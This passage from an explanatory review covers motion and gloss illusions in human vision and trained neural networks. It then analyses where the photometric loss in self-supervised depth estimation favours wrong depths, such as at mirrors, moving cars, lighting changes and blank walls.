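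Most of the evidence so far concerns contrast, which the model's creators already knew affected perceived speed. In *Perceptual distortions of speed at low luminance*, Hammett, Champion and Thompson (2006) tested the "predictive, rather than the descriptive" power of the slow prior by dimming the patterns. Vision generally gets worse in dim light, so the prior should have more influence and the patterns should look slower. Instead, people overestimated the speed of dim patterns that moved faster than about 4 degrees per second, and judged slower ones almost correctly.

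Sixteen years later, *Perceived speed at low luminance* (Freeman and Powell, 2022) examined the link between dim light and noise. Freeman and Powell were surprised to find that people distinguished speeds better in dim light, apparently because the perceived contrast of dim patterns changed with speed and provided an extra clue. When they removed the clue, dimming no longer affected how well people could tell speeds apart, but it still made patterns look faster by the same amount. A prior cannot explain a change in perceived speed when the noise stays the same.

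In a final experiment, they added noise to the display itself, and perceived speed fell as the model predicts. They conclude that a slow prior does operate, but that dim light raises the speed measurements it is applied to. If they are right, the forecast failed because it relied on an untested assumption, common to most such models, that the brain's first measurements of speed are correct on average.

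Another attempted extension concerns the Aubert–Fleischl effect, in which an object looks slower when people follow it with their eyes than when they keep their eyes still. *A Bayesian Model of Perceived Head-Centered Velocity during Smooth Pursuit Eye Movement* attributes this to noisier signals about the speed of the eyes, which give the slow prior more influence over perceived speed. A recent study of 50 people, *Failure to replicate the Aubert-Fleischl effect*, did not find the large effect it had predicted. It concludes that the effect depends heavily on context and that its data do not support the explanation by a slow prior.

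The idea has worked better at the edge of vision. Seriès and Seitz describe researchers who reasoned, before running their test, that the prior there should favour outward motion, because a person moving forward sees the surroundings stream outwards. When the researchers tested how people see patterns away from the centre of their gaze, stationary patterns often appeared to drift outwards, and patterns moving inwards at up to 7 degrees per second could look still.

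More recently, *Hierarchical motion perception as causal inference* applied the prior to movement relative to a larger moving group, such as a passenger's movement relative to a train. Friction usually keeps things that touch from moving relative to each other. Fitting the model to people's reports gave every participant a prior with most of its weight at exactly zero. This supports a preference for stillness, but again the prior was inferred from the behaviour it explains.

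### A network that learned the illusions without a slow world

If people underestimate speed because most things around them move slowly, a system that sees all speeds equally often should not make the same errors. In *But Still It Moves*, Rideaux and Welchman (2020) trained such a system, a small neural network called MotionNet. They made 64,000 short clips by sliding patches of photographs in eight directions at eight speeds, with every combination equally common, and used the correct answers to train the network to identify each clip's speed and direction. On new clips it chose the right combination about 80% of the time, compared with 1.6% for guessing.

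MotionNet nevertheless underestimated the speed of faint stripes, and its estimates for a faint, narrow rhombus pointed diagonally. Rideaux and Welchman traced the cause to the photographs. Neighbouring points in a photograph tend to have similar brightness. A slow clip shows almost the same points in every frame, while a fast clip sweeps across more varied ones, so its brightness varies more overall. Low contrast is therefore a clue to slow movement. The clue is weak (the correlation between speed and contrast was only 0.19 in 5,000 clips), but the network learned it.

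MotionNet's bias toward slow speeds is in its offsets. Each unit multiplies the image by its weights and adds a fixed number, the offset. When contrast falls, the weighted part shrinks but the offset stays the same, so the offset has more influence on the output.

Rideaux and Welchman then changed the training clips and trained new networks:

- When they reversed the link between speed and contrast, the new networks overestimated the speed of faint patterns.
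- Blurring the photographs, which makes neighbouring points more alike, strengthened the preference for slow speeds, and sharpening them weakened it.
- When they made fast clips twice as common as slow ones, or the reverse, both kinds of network still underestimated the speed of faint patterns.

These results show that MotionNet's illusion came from the link between speed and contrast. A human brain could still have learned a different rule, so the researchers tested a case where the two explanations predict different results. They asked eight people to compare the speeds of striped patterns, some of them faint and others with normal contrast but a speed that jittered around a steady average. Both kinds should look slower than normal patterns if uncertainty of any kind strengthens a slow prior, but only the faint ones should if the brain uses contrast as a clue to speed.

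The faint patterns looked slower, but the researchers found no reliable slowing of the jittering ones. People judged the jittering patterns less consistently than the faint ones, so a general slow prior should have affected the jittering patterns more. With eight participants, the experiment could have missed a small slowing, but the two conditions clearly differed. A defender of the slow prior could reply that jitter in a pattern differs from noise inside the visual system. Freeman and Powell's result also makes the finding harder to interpret, because noise in their display did reduce perceived speed.

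If Rideaux and Welchman are right about people, Weiss and colleagues correctly predicted the illusions but started from a wrong assumption. Both explanations involve a preference for slow speeds that grows stronger as contrast falls, and most of the illusions in the 2002 paper depend on low contrast. More illusions of this kind would therefore not have shown which explanation was correct. Rideaux and Welchman accept that a prior is at work here, but argue that earlier models misidentified its source.

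Either explanation may be enough to predict which patterns will look too slow, but the difference between them matters for unfamiliar cases and for remedies. Someone who blamed MotionNet's errors on the prevalence of slow motion in its training data would add fast clips, and the errors would remain. Changing the link between speed and contrast reversed them.

In people, however, seeing more fast motion seems to change the illusion. Seriès and Seitz report an experiment in which two groups judged the direction of faint moving lines on five consecutive days, without feedback on their answers. The lines moved at 4 degrees per second for one group and 8 for the other. At first, both groups too often saw the lines move at right angles to their length, the slowest motion that fits the view. In the group that practised with fast lines, this error faded and after three days turned into its opposite,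 while the other group did not change. Part of the shift lasted from one day to the next. A slow prior that people keep updating would explain this result. MotionNet's errors, by contrast, persisted even when fast clips were twice as common as slow ones.

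## Human-like illusions in trained networks

MotionNet's illusions came from a regularity in its training clips, and changing the clips changed the illusions. The reverse experiment keeps the images the same and changes the training signal. If two networks learn from the same images and only one makes human-like mistakes, the images alone cannot explain those mistakes. Vision scientists have run this experiment with judgements of gloss and slant.

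### Two signals for the same glossy surfaces

A surface looks glossy because of its highlights, but highlights also depend on the lighting and the surface's shape. People confuse these causes in consistent ways. For example, a bumpy surface usually looks glossier than a flatter one of the same material. Storrs and colleagues investigated which training signal would lead a network to make the same mistakes.

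The researchers used computer graphics to make 10,000 images of bumpy surfaces seen from above. About half were glossy and half nearly matte, while the colour, lighting and depth of the bumps varied at random. Ten networks learned only to model the images. Each compressed an image into ten numbers, then predicted its pixels one at a time from the top left corner, using those numbers and the pixels already filled in. The training signal was the probability the network gave to the real pixels. Ten other networks of a different design learned from correct labels to sort the images into high and low gloss.

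The image-modelling networks do not output a gloss rating, so the team derived one. They found the flat boundary that best separated glossy from matte images in the space of the ten numbers, and used an image's distance from this boundary as its predicted gloss. They did the same with the label-trained networks, which also had a layer of ten numbers. Twenty people then rated the gloss of 50 new surfaces from 1 to 6.

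In a further experiment, the team rendered hundreds of seven-image sequences in which the bumps got deeper but the material stayed the same. They ran every sequence through both kinds of network and selected 20 for which the predictions clearly disagreed. Two groups of 20 people then compared the images in pairs. The table gives R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and negative for predictions worse than always guessing the average.

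| Test | Trained to model images | Trained on correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting new images into glossy and matte | 99.3% | 99.4% |
| Predicting people's ratings of 50 surfaces (R²) | 0.84 | 0.40 |
| Predicting people's judgements as bumps deepen (median R²) | 0.71 | −1.45 |

The true reflectance of the 50 surfaces predicted people's ratings with an R² of 0.73, so the image-modelling networks predicted the ratings better than the correct answers did. This suggests that the networks shared some human errors, although people may also use a rating scale unevenly. The sequences are stronger evidence, because someone who judged gloss correctly would find all seven images in a sequence equally glossy. People usually found the deeper bumps glossier, but in 7 of the 20 sequences apparent gloss peaked at a medium depth. The image-modelling networks predicted which of the two patterns would occur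 in 18 of the 20.

A last experiment used 40 pairs of images that showed the same material with different bumps or lighting. The networks' predictions correlated with people's choices at 0.70. The advantage here was small, since features from a network trained to recognise objects reached 0.64.

The predictions for the sequences and pairs were forecasts, because the team had them before anyone made the judgements. (For ten of the sequences, the researchers also chose some images in which they themselves saw the illusion.) But the researchers got these forecasts by training a network and measuring its errors, not by deriving them from the signal's assumptions.

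The label-trained networks' accuracy shows that the images contain enough information to separate gloss from bumpiness. But the image-modelling signal allows such errors because it scores only the predicted pixels. It does not directly reward a network for keeping gloss and bumpiness apart in its ten numbers, so it gives little information about how to separate them. Storrs and colleagues suggest that human errors also come from only partially separating the causes of an image.

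People see a bright spot as a highlight only if it fits the shading around it, but the networks lacked this sensitivity. When Storrs and colleagues shifted the highlights sideways, the networks' predicted gloss hardly changed. The team thinks this is because their still images contained too little information about three-dimensional shape.

### Signal or architecture?

The two groups of gloss networks differed in architecture as well as in training signal. Storrs and colleagues trained 28 more networks with different depths, learning rates and other settings, and every image-modelling network that trained properly predicted people's gloss judgements better than any label-trained network did. However, the researchers never trained the same architecture on both signals.

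Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, did this with a network that can learn from both signals at once. An ordinary classifier gives each possible label y a score for an image x. Their network treats the score as a measure of how well the image and label go together, which lets it estimate both the probability of a label given the image, p(y|x), and the probability of the image itself, p(x). Training maximises the average of

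(1 − α)·log p(y|x) + α·c·log p(x)

where c keeps the two parts at a similar strength. Setting α to 0 trains the network only to label images, and setting it to 1 trains it only to model them.

On the gloss test, a network trained only to label images matched people better than one trained only to model them, the reverse of the earlier result. A network trained on an equal mix of the two tasks did best, and also beat both of the original networks. Chang Ortega and colleagues conclude that differences in architecture had distorted the original comparison. In five other tests of human likeness, a mix again came closest to people. The best α ranged from 0.3, for recognising objects from the same parts of a picture as people do, to 0.8, for matching how people disagree about ambiguous pictures.

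Their image-modelling signal differed from the original one, though. It raises the probability of real images relative to images sampled from the network, without requiring the network to compress a picture and predict it pixel by pixel. The result is evidence against a general advantage for image modelling, but compression may still lead to human-like errors in judging gloss.

### Slant from polka dots

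Polka dots on a slanted wall look smaller and flatter as the wall recedes, so people can judge its slant from the dots alone. Experiments by the psychologist James Todd and his colleagues found four biases in these judgements:

- Convex surfaces, which bulge towards the viewer, look more slanted than concave ones.
- A surface looks more slanted when it fills a wider field of view.
- People confuse convex and concave surfaces more often when the field of view is narrow.
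- Surfaces with regular patterns look more slanted than surfaces with irregular ones.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *On Human-like Biases in Convolutional Neural Networks for the Perception of Slant*, rendered 2,000 images of two dotted planes that met at a vertical edge, like a half-open book. They made another 10,000 in which the regularity of the dots varied. Four network designs learned to compress each image into 64 numbers and rebuild it. Two other designs learned from correct answers, either the true slant or only whether the surface was convex. They trained ten copies of each network. As in the gloss study, they found a boundary inside each rebuilding network, between convex and concave images, and used each image's distance from it as a stand-in for perceived slant.

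All four rebuilding designs showed the first three biases. In the main design, for example, the network confused convex and concave surfaces only when the field of view was 25 degrees or less. Three designs also showed the bias towards regular patterns, but U-Net did not. It has shortcuts that carry fine detail past the 64 numbers, so it does not need to use those numbers to record how regular the dots are. The bias appeared when the team removed the shortcuts. The networks trained on true slant had no reliable average error and no reliable difference between convex and concave surfaces.

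This contrast is weaker than it looks, because the team measured the two groups differently. They judged the slant-trained networks by their outputs, but judged the rebuilding networks, which do not output a slant, by distances inside the network. Distances inside the slant-trained networks also grew with the field of view before levelling off, and in one design they were larger, relative to the true slant, when the dots were regular. Some of the apparent bias may therefore come from using distance as the measure. Every image also had the same number of pixels, so a wider field of view squeezed more distortion of the dots into the same space. Wang and colleagues say they do not know how much this affected the results.

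They do not claim that people and networks judge slant in the same way, and write that "similar prediction does not imply a similar mechanism". Todd and his colleagues had already shown that relying on a simple measurement of the image, such as how much dot size changes across it, can produce the same biases. People and networks could both rely on such a measurement but compute it in different ways.

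### Predicting the next video frame

Rotating snakes is a still picture of rings that seem to turn, made of black, blue, white and yellow blocks. Watanabe, Kitaoka and colleagues (2018), in *Illusory Motion Reproduced by Deep Neural Networks Trained for Prediction*, tested the picture on PredNet, a network that learns to predict the next frame of a video. They trained PredNet on about five hours of footage from cameras on the caps of visitors to Disney World in Florida. The training signal was the squared difference between the predicted frame and the real one.

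The team then gave the network 20 identical copies of the snakes picture. The correct prediction was another copy, but the predicted frames rotated slightly, in the direction people report seeing. Similar pictures that look still to people produced no rotation.

Kirubeswaran and Storrs (2023), in *Inconsistent illusory motion in predictive coding deep neural networks*, repeated the test with ten new PredNets trained with the same architecture, videos and signal but different random starting weights. Four networks predicted rotation in the direction people see, one predicted it in the opposite direction, and five predicted little or no rotation. No network predicted rotation for a grey version of the picture, which people also see turning. Ten more networks trained on grey video also failed on it.

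Four of the ten networks predicted clockwise motion for a related pattern of colour gradients, and four others predicted anticlockwise motion. People also vary. In one study of an early version of the illusion, 41% saw no motion, motion in the unusual direction or motion that kept changing direction. But the PredNet results mean that the next-frame signal, videos and architecture together are not enough to forecast how a network will respond to the snakes.

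Predictive networks can still help find new illusions. *Motion Illusions Generated Using Predictive Neural Networks Also Fool Humans* (Sinapayen and Watanabe, 2021) used them to design static images that seem to move, and people saw the motion too. *Motion illusion-like patterns extracted from photo and art images* (Kobayashi, Kitaoka and colleagues, 2022) ran 1,500 paintings, photographs and illusions through such networks, and the networks' predictions clearly separated a group of illusions from the other images.

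The evidence is clearer for Benham's top, a black-and-white disc on which people see faint colours when it spins. In *Predictive Networks Generate Motion-Induced Color Illusions* (2026), Ueda, Sinapayen and Watanabe showed the spinning disc to networks trained to predict video frames, and faint colours appeared in the predictions. Nautilus' *AI Can See Optical Illusions* (2026) reports that moving the arcs on the disc or reversing its spin changed the colours much as it does for people.

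According to the National Institute for Basic Biology's *Why Do We See Colors in a Black-and-White Top?* (2026), Ueda and colleagues also varied the training videos, using natural scenes, computer graphics and simple clips of moving red, green and blue squares, and the illusory colours depended on the colours of the moving objects. They propose that a network learns which colours go with which movements and then adds these colours to the moving arcs. The training signal was the same throughout, so predicting the illusory colours would also require taking the videos into account.

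### Removing noise and blur

A grey square looks darker on a white background than on a black one. Gomez-Villa, Martín and colleagues (2018), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Deceived by Visual Illusions*, found human-like responses to such illusions in networks trained to remove noise or blur from photographs, or to correct for the colour of the light.

In a larger study, *Visual Illusions Also Deceive Convolutional Neural Networks*, Gomez-Villa, Martín and colleagues (2019) trained six small networks to remove noise, blur or both from photographs. The training signal was the squared difference between the network's output and the original photograph. The team then tested the networks on five brightness illusions, in which areas of the same grey look different to people. In about 80% of cases, the greys in the output shifted in the direction people see. A much deeper network, which another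 team had trained to remove noise, hardly changed the pictures. It reproduced only two of the five illusions, with very small shifts.

The illusion pictures contain no noise, so a network trained to remove noise should return them unchanged, and any change to the greys is an error by the standard of its training signal. A small network may use the surroundings to estimate a patch's true brightness, which usually helps with noisy photographs, while a deeper network may get more evidence from the patch itself. If so, the illusion comes partly from limited capacity, and a forecast based only on the training signal would wrongly predict it for the deeper network.

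Gomez-Villa and colleagues suggest that simple illusions appear in any system that has to perform basic visual tasks in natural surroundings. The deeper network is an exception, because most of its small shifts did not go in the human direction, giving it slight illusions that people lack. The team also simulated an experiment in which people adjust a colour on a neutral background until it looks the same as a patch on a coloured one. This method measures illusions in the same units for people and networks, and the small networks' illusions differed from human ones. More recently, *The Art of Deception* reports human-like shifts in brightness and colour inside diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in many steps.

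### Networks without the human errors

In the double-drift illusion, a striped patch moves along a straight path while its stripes drift at right angles to that path. People who see it out of the corner of their eye think the patch is moving at a slant. Maechler and Soni (2025), in *Video DNNs do not see motion illusions*, looked for this error inside networks that process video by measuring how similar each network's internal responses to different clips were. If a network shared the illusion, the striped patch should produce responses like those to a patch that really moves at a slant. But the responses of every network they tested followed the true path.

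The network that Maechler and Soni describe in detail had learned to recognise human actions, such as those in short online videos. It did not show the illusion. One theory holds that the illusion arises because people are unsure where a striped patch is and use the movement of its stripes to help locate it. A network that receives exact pixels has little such uncertainty, so this result is compatible with the theory. Maechler and Soni also blurred the frames the way vision blurs away from the centre of gaze, but the results did not change.

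Kubota and Fukiage (2025), in *Accuracy Does Not Guarantee Human-Likeness*, collected distance estimates from about 3,000 people for 16 points in each of 1,306 photographs of roads and rooms, and compared them with estimates from 69 depth networks. For each photograph, they removed the part of the estimates that the true distances could explain, then calculated how closely the remaining human and network errors matched.

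Human errors were very consistent. When the team split the participants into two halves, the halves' errors correlated at 0.94 for roads and 0.96 for rooms, after a standard correction for the smaller groups. Most networks' errors somewhat resembled people's, but much less than people's errors resembled each other. The networks with the most human-like errors had intermediate accuracy, while the most accurate networks made errors that resembled one another's but not people's. The method compares the pattern of errors, not their size, so the accurate networks' small errors alone do not explain this difference.

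Some of the 69 networks learned from measured distances and others from the photometric loss, but neither signal consistently gave more human-like errors. The networks also differed in architecture and training data, so this was not a controlled test of the training signal. The correlation between a network's human-likeness scores on roads and rooms was only 0.28, which suggests that human likeness was not a stable property of a network.

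### From a shared illusion to a shared cause

Different causes can produce the same illusion. Bach and Atala-Gérard (2020), in *The Rotating Snakes Illusion Is a Straightforward Consequence of Nonlinearity*, derived the rotating snakes illusion from a standard model of motion detectors whose responses level off when the input is strong. The model is not trained to predict video and has no adjustable parameters. It predicts that certain shades of grey will reverse the apparent rotation, as they do for people. Cheng, Rosario and colleagues (2026), in *Neural networks reveal candidate computational mechanisms underlying anomalous motion illusions*, note that no explanation of the snakes has gained general acceptance.

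If a network shows an illusion, its combination of training signal, data and architecture is enough to produce it. The human illusion may still have a different cause, and how strongly the match suggests a shared one depends partly on how easily the network could have matched people by luck. Rotation has only two directions, so a network that assigns the snakes a random direction has a 50% chance of matching people. Matching how apparent gloss rises and falls across 20 sequences is much less likely to happen by luck, especially when a rival network trained on the same images fails to do so.

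A missing illusion can be more informative than a shared one. Maechler and Soni point out that systems that work in the same way must represent things similarly, although similar representations can also come from different mechanisms. A clear mismatch is therefore evidence against a shared mechanism, provided the network and the people had comparable input. PredNet's failure on the grey snakes meets this condition fairly well, since training on grey video did not help.

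The most direct test of a suspected cause is to change it and see whether the illusion changes in both people and networks. For networks, this only requires retraining. People are harder to retrain, but five days of practice with fast-moving lines shifted a motion illusion in one experiment, which shows that some of their expectations can change. Ueda and colleagues' explanation of Benham's top could be tested in a similar way. If the colours come from learned links between movement and colour, people who spend several days watching scenes in which moving objects have unusual colours might begin to see different colours on the disc.

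## Photometric consistency and the scenes that break it

Studies of illusions usually start from an error and look for its cause. In self-supervised depth estimation, we can start from the cause and predict the error, because the training signal follows from the geometry of cameras. Before training a network, we can calculate which depth gives the lowest loss in a scene, and so where the signal favors the wrong depth.

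### From a predicted depth to a loss

Training rebuilds each video frame from a neighbouring one. For a pixel with predicted depth d, the program calculates where its point should appear in the neighbouring frame:

d′p′ = K(R·d·K⁻¹p + τ)

Here p is the pixel's position and K describes the camera's lens and sensor. K⁻¹ turns the position into a direction, and multiplying by the depth d gives a point in space. R and τ are the estimated rotation and shift that convert the point to the coordinates of the second camera position. K then turns the result into a pixel position p′ at depth d′.

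Most of the forecasts need only two simple movements. If u is the pixel's horizontal distance from the image centre and the camera does not rotate, then:

- when the camera moves right by b, u′ = u − f·b/d;
- when it moves forward by t, u′ = u·d/(d − t).

The focal length f, measured in pixels, sets how large things appear. With f = 500, if the camera moves 10 cm sideways, a point 2 m away shifts by 25 pixels and a point 5 m away shifts by 10 pixels.

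The new position usually falls between pixels, so the program blends the colours of the four nearest ones. Blending makes the colour change smoothly with depth, so the program can calculate the slope of the loss during training. But only those four pixels affect the slope, so it can point the wrong way when the first guess is far off.

The program compares the rebuilt frame Î with the real frame I. Godard and colleagues use the usual mixture:

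loss = (α/2)·(1 − SSIM(I, Î)) + (1 − α)·|I − Î|, with α = 0.85

Structural similarity (SSIM) compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of small patches and equals 1 when they are identical. The second part of the loss is the plain difference in colour. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a patch with an SSIM of 0.9 and an average difference of 0.05 has a loss of 0.05.

A smoothness term discourages abrupt changes in depth:

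|∂x δ|·e^(−|∂x I|) + |∂y δ|·e^(−|∂y I|)

where δ is the inverse depth, 1/d, divided by its average over the image. The exponentials reduce the penalty where the image itself changes abruptly, since a visible edge is often the edge of an object. Godard and colleagues multiply this term by only 0.001, so it matters mainly where the photometric loss is nearly flat.

In every scene, doubling all the depths and the camera's shift leaves every p′ unchanged, so video from a single camera cannot reveal absolute distances. *SA4Depth* (2026) reports that the scales of the predicted depths and movements fluctuate widely between scenes, which makes training less stable. Using two cameras a known distance apart removes the ambiguity.

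### The assumptions and their forecasts

The true depth gives the lowest loss if surfaces are matte, the light and exposure stay constant, only the camera moves, each point is visible in both frames, and the image has enough texture to tell places apart. Yun, Lee and Rhee write in *Improving 360° Monocular Depth Estimation via Non-local Dense Prediction Transformer* (2021) that self-supervised depth learning often has "incorrect or non-unique solutions". Incorrect solutions arise in misleading regions and non-unique ones in uninformative regions.

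| Assumption | Where it fails | Type of region | Expected depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matte surfaces | Flat mirrors, highlights on tables | Misleading | Too far |
| Still scene | Cars ahead, oncoming cars | Misleading | Too far for cars ahead, too near for oncoming ones |
| Constant light and exposure | Automatic exposure, a lamp on the camera | Misleading | Depends on the shading |
| Every point visible in both frames | Background beside a near object | Misleading | Too near |
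| Enough texture | Blank walls, repeated patterns | Mostly uninformative | Depends on the prior |

### Mirrors and highlights

Suppose a camera is 2 m from a flat mirror that reflects a lamp 3 m in front of the glass. By the law of reflection, the lamp's image lies 3 m behind the glass, and it stays there when the camera moves. If the camera moves 10 cm sideways, the image shifts by 10 pixels, as a real lamp 5 m away would. A predicted depth of 5 m therefore reconstructs the lamp perfectly. The correct depth of 2 m, which is the distance to the mirror, gives a shift of 25 pixels and so misplaces the lamp by 15 pixels.

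In general, the depth with the lowest loss is the distance to the mirror plus the distance from the mirror to the reflected object. The depth error should therefore be small where a mirror reflects a chair standing against it and large where the same mirror reflects a window across the room.

The highlights that Shi and colleagues studied follow the same rule. But a polished table also shows its own grain, which shifts by the correct amount. The loss should therefore favour the wrong depth only where the reflection is stronger than the grain.

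Curved reflective surfaces change the predicted depth error. A polished ball with a radius of 10 cm forms the image of a distant lamp only about 5 cm behind its surface, so the error should be small. The inside of a polished bowl with the same radius forms the image about 5 cm in front of the metal, so the estimated depth should be too small.

A reflection misleads the program only if the program treats it as part of the surface. *Self-supervised Monocular Depth Estimation on Water Scenes via Specular Reflection Prior* (2024) treats the reflection in a lake as a second view of the shore, taken by a virtual camera. A single photograph then contains two views, and the photometric loss between them can serve as a training signal for depth.

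### Moving cars

Suppose a camera advances by t between two frames while a car at distance Z moves m in the same direction. The car is then Z − t + m away, so a point on it moves from u to u·Z/(Z − t + m). The program assumes a still scene, in which a point at depth d would move to u·d/(d − t). Setting the two positions equal gives the depth that rebuilds the car best:

d = Z·t/(t − m)

For a car 20 m away and a camera that advances 1 m per frame:

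| Car's movement between frames | Depth with the lowest loss |
|---|---|
| 1 m towards the camera | 10 m |
| None | 20 m |
| 0.5 m away from the camera | 40 m |
| 0.8 m away | 100 m |
| 1 m away | Infinite |
| 1.5 m away | Infinite, but without an exact match |

At ten frames per second, the fourth row describes a camera travelling at 36 km/h behind a car moving at 29 km/h. The formula no longer depends on the pixel's position u, so the depth of every point on the car is wrong by the same factor. The loss is therefore the same for the real car as for a still one five times as far away and five times as large. A car moving faster than the camera shrinks in the image, which no still object does as the camera approaches it. The closest match is a still car at infinite depth, whose image would not change.

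Wu, Lyu and colleagues (2024) derived this result in *DO3D* and checked it on real losses. They tried depths across the whole valid range, rebuilt the frame with each one and plotted the loss. For a static object, the loss was lowest at the true depth. For a moving object, it kept falling as the depth increased towards infinity. In a computer-generated driving scene, they also rebuilt moving objects at a tenth of their true depth and at five times their true depth, and the larger depth gave a much better reconstruction. These individual examples confirm the mechanism but don't show how often it occurs.

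The body of the camera's own vehicle is an extreme case. It may be the nearest thing in the picture, but it never moves relative to the camera, so the loss favours an infinite depth. Guizilini, Vasiljevic and colleagues point out in *Full Surround Monodepth from Multiple Cameras* (2021) that the usual filter for unmoving pixels often fails here, because shiny bodywork reflects the changing surroundings.

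People who cross the camera's path are harder to rebuild. Suppose a pedestrian is 20 m ahead and 4 m to the right, and the camera again advances 1 m. If the pedestrian steps 10 cm to the right, the horizontal movement in the image fits a still object about 14 m away. If the pedestrian steps 10 cm to the left instead, it fits one 39 m away. In both cases, the vertical movement of the head and feet still fits the true distance of 20 m, so no single depth rebuilds the whole person.

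These calculations give the best depth for one pair of frames, but the finished network takes a single photograph as input. If the photograph does not show how fast a car is moving, the network has to predict a compromise between the depths that fit parked and moving cars. The errors should therefore be largest for objects that usually keep pace with the camera in the training videos. Clues such as a car's lane may help the network distinguish such cars from parked ones.

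The depth signal is also weak near the point the camera is moving towards. When the camera moves straight ahead, a point in the centre of the image stays there whatever its depth. Even 5 pixels from the centre, a point 20 m away moves by only a quarter of a pixel. A car directly ahead often occupies this part of the image, so the signal about its depth is weak even when the car is parked.

### Changes in light and exposure

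A change in brightness can look like a shift. Suppose a wall 5 m away gets 1 unit brighter with each pixel to the right. When the camera moves 10 cm to the right, each point shifts 10 pixels to the left. If automatic exposure also makes the second frame 3 units brighter, a point's original brightness now appears 13 pixels to the left, which corresponds to a depth of 3.8 m. On a wall that gets darker to the right, it appears 7 pixels to the left, which corresponds to 7.1 m.

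Fine texture limits this error because it gives the program something to match other than shading. SSIM also helps because it depends less on overall brightness than the plain colour difference. Automatic exposure brightens some frames and darkens others, so many of the errors should cancel over a long video.

A lamp attached to the camera has a more consistent effect. If an endoscope moves down a long, smooth tube of even colour, its lamp moves with it, so every frame looks the same. The loss is then lowest when the model predicts that the walls are infinitely far away or that the camera has not moved. Real tissue has blood vessels and folds that move through the picture, but in the smooth stretches between them the shading still biases the model towards predicting too little movement. *SHADeS* describes one early remedy, which adjusts the brightness of the frames before comparing them.

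### Edges and points that disappear from view

Suppose a wide pillar stands 2 m from the camera, in front of a wall 5 m away. When the camera moves 10 cm to the right, the pillar shifts 15 pixels further left in the image than the wall does and covers a strip of the wall to its left. For a point in that strip, the true depth matches the wall's colour against the pillar's, so the loss is high. Matching the point to uncovered wall requires a larger shift to the left, which corresponds to a nearer object. The program should therefore place the strip too near, which makes the pillar look wider than it is.

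The previous frame, taken from further left, usually shows the strip uncovered. Godard and colleagues therefore use whichever neighbouring frame gives the lower loss at each pixel. Some points leave the picture altogether, which is a bigger problem when the views differ greatly. Guizilini and colleagues report that consecutive frames from one camera overlap by more than 90%, but views from different cameras around a car overlap by only 10–20%.

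Even a perfectly visible edge can disrupt training. Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Frequency-Aware Self-Supervised Monocular Depth Estimation*, use the example of a black chimney against white clouds. The pixels along the chimney's outline are grey because each one mixes the colours of the chimney and the cloud. No single depth can describe both objects, so the loss at these pixels stays high whatever the network predicts, and training keeps adjusting the weights in response.

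### Blank walls and repeated patterns

In *Feature-metric Loss for Self-supervised Learning of Depth and Egomotion*, Shu, Yu and colleagues (2020) report that the photometric loss is flat on surfaces without texture, such as blank walls, and has several separate minima for pixels that resemble others nearby. A related gap is the aperture problem, familiar from human vision. If the camera moves sideways, a long horizontal stripe shifts along its own length and gives no clue to its distance.

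The smoothness term fills such gaps. It penalises every change in inverse depth, but less at visible edges. For a blank wall that runs from 2 m to 10 m away from the camera, the penalty is lowest when the whole wall has a single depth and all the changes fall at its borders. The network then places the near end too far away and the far end too near, as if the wall had turned to face the camera. Zhan, Weerasekera and colleagues (2019), in *Self-supervised Learning for Single View Depth and Surface Normal Estimation*, describe this error in evenly coloured regions. They replace the prior with one that favours smooth changes in a surface's orientation, which allows slanted walls. A network may also have learned from textured corridors how walls usually recede, so this forecast is less certain than the one for mirrors.

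Repeated patterns allow more specific predictions. Suppose the slats of a fence 5 m away are 4 pixels apart in the image. When the camera moves 10 cm sideways, the fence shifts by 10 pixels, but shifts of 6 or 14 pixels, which correspond to depths of 8.3 m and 3.6 m, line up the slats just as well. The network may therefore predict one of a few specific wrong depths, although the pattern alone does not determine which. *FG-Depth* (2023) similarly reports that the photometric loss has several minima of about the same value where texture is low or colours change between frames.

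Small differences between the frames can turn such a tie into a misleading region. In an area of fine texture, Chen and colleagues found that a very wrong depth scored better than the true one, while a tiny error received a large penalty. They measured the problem by calculating the "fairness degree", the share of possible answers at which the loss slopes towards the truth. It is 1 for a network that learns directly from measured distances, but was 8/15, just over half, for the photometric loss in their example. Blurring the images first raised it to 13/15, because each blurred pixel carries information from a wider area. The calculation covers a single patch of one training image, so it does not show how common such regions are.

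### Does a lower loss mean better depth?

Li, Drenkow and colleagues (2021), in *On the Sins of Image Synthesis Loss for Self-supervised Depth Estimation*, tested the loss more broadly. They took five trained depth networks, four of which compare two views instead of working from a single image, and trained them further with the photometric loss on images from streets, indoor scenes, endoscopy and a computer-generated room. They supplied the true camera positions and excluded points not visible in both views, so errors in estimating camera movement and hidden points could not explain the results.

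They first calculated the loss at the true depths. It was 0.120 for the street images, 0.053 for the indoor scenes, 0.035 for the computer-generated room and 0.023 for endoscopy. The street depths came from a laser scanner, so measurement errors may explain part of that loss, but the depths for the computer-generated room were exact. They then examined individual pixels to see whether a wrong depth would have a lower loss than the true one, which a loss above zero does not prove. The lowest loss was away from the true depth at highlights, at the edges of objects, and in plain or repeated texture.

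The team then tracked the loss and the depth error over 200 passes through the training images. On average, the depth error was only weakly related to the loss, or rose as the loss fell, in 54% of the validation data. The share was 61% for the training images, so a failure to generalise to new images cannot fully explain the mismatch.

Networks that started with large errors usually improved, and one network's average error on street images fell from 8.3 to 1.9 pixels of shift. Networks that were already accurate often got worse. In the most extreme case, the error in the computer-generated room rose from 2 to 22 pixels. Smoothness terms did not reliably prevent this. The pattern makes sense if the training signal is roughly right across most of an image but wrong in particular places. An inaccurate network can still improve a lot by learning from the reliable places, but an accurate one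 has little left to learn except the signal's errors.

Li and colleagues used collections of only 8 to 150 training images, so their percentages may not apply to networks trained on many thousands of frames. They also reviewed 127 papers that used this kind of loss, and none had reported the problem. Researchers who check only the final accuracy can easily miss it, because a network may get worse after its best point and still end training more accurate than it began.

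### Failed matches in human vision

People also judge depth by matching the views from their two eyes, and reflections disturb this matching too. Muryy, Fleming and Welchman (2016) found in *'Proto-rivalry'* that the human visual system uses the disturbance as evidence that a surface is glossy.

Muryy and colleagues made computer images of mirrored, potato-shaped objects, one for each eye. In a "painted" version, they fixed the reflections to the surface like a pattern. The two versions look almost the same to one eye. With both eyes, the painted object looks matte, because its pattern matches easily between the eyes. Reflections on a curved mirror match poorly, because they can differ in height between the two eyes and their apparent depth can change too abruptly for the brain to combine the views. The researchers call the result proto-rivalry, a state in which the brain can only just merge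 the two images.

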